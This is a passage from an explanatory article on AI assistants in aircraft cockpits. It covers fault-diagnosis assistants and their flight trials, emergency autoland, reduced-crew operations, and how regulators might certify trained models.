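Fault diagnosis may transfer more directly, because pilots face much the same questions when a warning light comes on in a military transport as in an airliner. *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach) describes an iPad assistant that searches checklists and manuals for the pages that fit a problem. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, as does the Brazilian tool MATE. An earlier version from the same laboratory, described in *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025), also took in live data from a flight simulator, so that the language model's advice could reflect the aircraft's current state and the weather as well as the manual.

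The Stanford team and the US Air Force Test Pilot School then tested the assistant in flight. Twenty-four of the school's pilots flew a Learjet 25, a small business jet, through two purpose-built scenarios, one with the assistant and one without. The team wanted to measure workload, decisions and how well pilots diagnosed confusing failures. It used a moving simulator at Stanford for rare and cascading failures that were too dangerous to create in the air.

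This is close to the comparison that other cockpit advisers lack, but the team has not published any results, so no gain in speed or accuracy has been shown yet. In January 2026, FlightGlobal reported that the researchers were still analysing the data and planned a paper. They will need to show that any gain did not come from practice or from an easier fault in one of the two scenarios.

Marc Schlichting, a doctoral student on the project, says the assistant can return guidance within seconds, whereas pilots normally have to leaf through manuals. That doesn't include the time a pilot needs to read the answer and check that it fits the situation. The assistant would help most with an obscure fault. In an engine fire on take-off, crews perform the first steps from memory, so a search could easily slow them down.

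Accuracy matters more than speed in a procedure that damages the aircraft if done wrong. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests whether language models can carry out emergency procedures from a particular aircraft's handbook in a simulated cockpit. Its developers found that the models skip steps in some runs of a task but not in others, and sometimes apply general knowledge of aviation where that aircraft requires something different.

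Small error rates add up over a procedure. If an AI assistant gets each of ten steps right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole procedure right only about 90% of the time. Pilots reading a paper checklist also skip steps, so the useful comparison is between crews using the assistant and crews using the checklist. Showing the original checklist page beside the assistant's answer would at least let the crew catch an omission.

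### Software that takes over in an emergency

Airliners carry terrain warning systems that compare the aircraft's position with a stored map, as the military's automatic ground collision avoidance does. The civil systems typically give a caution about a minute before a predicted impact and a "pull up" warning at around 30 seconds, but the pilot has to fly the manoeuvre.

Civil designers can't copy the fighter's automatic recovery unchanged, because it pulls 5 g and airliners normally have a design limit of 2.5 g. Gravity offsets 1 g of each pull, which leaves 1.5 g to bend the airliner's flight path, compared with 4 g for the fighter. In the earlier example of a 45-degree dive at 250 m a second, the fighter needed about 470 m to level out, while an airliner would need about 1,240 m. Airliners don't normally dive like that, but the same ratio applies to gentler descents. The software would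 therefore have to act much earlier, when an alert pilot might still be about to correct the problem, so it would interfere more often. A false GPS position could also trigger a needless pull-up with passengers out of their seats.

Emergency landing systems avoid some of this difficulty because they take over only when the pilot can't continue or has asked for help. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first approved in 2020 for a small turboprop, starts when a passenger presses a button or automatically if the pilot stops responding. It can then choose a runway based on factors such as fuel, weather and terrain, send controllers updates, and land and stop the aircraft. As with the fighter's ground avoidance, the alternative may be a fatal crash, so even a rough landing in the wrong place would be an improvement.

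Autoland completed its first real emergency landing on 20 December 2025, near Denver, after a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure and the system started automatically. The two pilots had put on oxygen masks and chose to leave it running. The flight is good evidence that Autoland can handle a real aircraft from descent to standstill, but not that it saved the pilots' lives, because they were conscious and could probably have landed the plane themselves.

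### Flying with fewer pilots

Some manufacturers and airlines hope that better automation will let one pilot do work that now takes two. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests. Single-pilot operations would remove the second pilot for the whole flight.

EASA, the European regulator, commissioned a study of both ideas and published its conclusions in 2025. The study found insufficient evidence that extended minimum-crew operations in current cockpits would be as safe as flying with two pilots. A pilot alone at the controls might fall ill, fall asleep or need to use the toilet, and would have nobody to catch mistakes. A resting pilot woken for an emergency could also be slow to think clearly. EASA turned its attention to "smart cockpit" technology whose benefits could first be demonstrated with two pilots on board.

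This finding concerns evidence and current equipment, so it doesn't rule out such flights permanently, but it does set a demanding standard for an AI copilot. If one pilot made a serious slip on one flight in 1,000 and the other caught 90% of these slips, one slip in 10,000 flights would go uncaught. Software would have to catch 90% of the same slips to replace the second pilot in this role alone, and it would also have to take over if the remaining pilot collapsed.

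European researchers are testing digital assistants for civil flight. The EU's JARVIS project put pilots in a simulator with one and tracked their eye movements, decisions and workload. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes the results as a guide to how far an assistant could support a lone pilot, but does not give them. *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* (2025), from the German aerospace centre (DLR), reports the first crewed flights of another assistant, DARWIN, in simulated emergencies.

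A second pilot could also sit on the ground. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *German Aerospace Center tests support systems for single- and two-pilot cockpits* reports simulator trials in which one pilot acted as remote co-pilot for up to eight aircraft, and pilots judged the support effective. The difficulty comes when several aircraft need help at once. If each of the eight needed help 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more would need it simultaneously about 6% of the time. A storm over one airport could affect all eight, so the figure might be much higher at such times.

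The US Air Force is paying for similar work on its transports and tankers, which may give civil regulators some early experience. FlightGlobal reports that Merlin Labs has a contract to demonstrate reduced-crew flying on the MC-130J, a special operations transport. Reliable Robotics signed a $174 million deal in August 2025 to supply a system that automates every phase of flight on a Cessna Caravan. Success on military aircraft would be useful evidence but not enough for civil approval, because a military operator can accept a risk for its own crews that a regulator would not accept for fare-paying passengers.

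### What certification demands

For large airliners, European and US regulators require each catastrophic failure condition to be extremely improbable, which their guidance defines as about one in a billion flight hours or less. "Catastrophic" usually means the loss of the aircraft with many deaths. The figure comes from a rough historical calculation. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the risk equally among them.

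Test flights cannot show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. To be 95% confident of that, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts and add backups. Two channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours, provided their failures are independent. Two copies of one trained model would not meet that condition, because they would make the same mistakes.

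Regulators require a disciplined development process for software and don't normally assign it a failure rate, because it doesn't wear out like a pump. The process is strictest for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Engineers have to trace each piece of code to a written requirement and test that each condition in a decision can change the outcome. This works badly for a trained model because its numbers don't correspond to particular requirements, and running every line of its code shows little about how it will respond to an unusual input.

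Mathematical proof can sometimes establish that a neural network has specific safety properties. The table for ACAS Xu took up about two gigabytes, so researchers trained small neural networks to approximate it. In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that some of these networks had certain safety properties over whole ranges of inputs, such as never advising a turn in a particular direction in a given situation. Each network had only 300 artificial neurons and five inputs. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody has a formula for "the correct advice about this warning light", so such proofs do not yet extend to the Stanford assistant.

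Another method is to put a simple, verified checker between the trained model and the controls, like the X-62A's software guardrails. Most of the evidence for safety then comes from verifying the checker rather than the model. This works well for enforcing limits such as a minimum altitude. It is much less useful for fault diagnosis, because a checker that could recognise every wrong answer would have to diagnose the fault itself.

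Developers can also seek approval for a system with less authority. If a crew would notice and correct bad advice, regulators may class the failure as "major" instead of catastrophic. The usual target then becomes one failure per 100,000 flight hours, which is 10,000 times the rate allowed for catastrophic failures. But this depends on pilots catching the error, and in Mosier's simulator experiment every pilot who received a false engine-fire message eventually shut the engine down. A developer who claims the less strict target should have to show, with trials like the one on the Learjet, how often crews reject wrong advice.

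The rules for trained models are still being developed. The EU's AI Act leaves the detailed requirements for aircraft to aviation law. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which are not binding until EASA adopts them. They cover software that assists people or works in a team with them, and call for developers to justify their training data, test how the model performs outside familiar conditions and explain its output to users.

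The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is a plan for developing guidance and does not set certification rules. It separates models that stop learning before they enter service from models that keep learning in use, and favours starting with lower-risk applications. A checklist-finding assistant with fixed weights would fit that approach. Retraining a model between flights, as Lockheed Martin did in Project Overwatch, would not fit easily, because a significant change to approved civil aviation software needs new evidence and approval before it is used on passenger flights.
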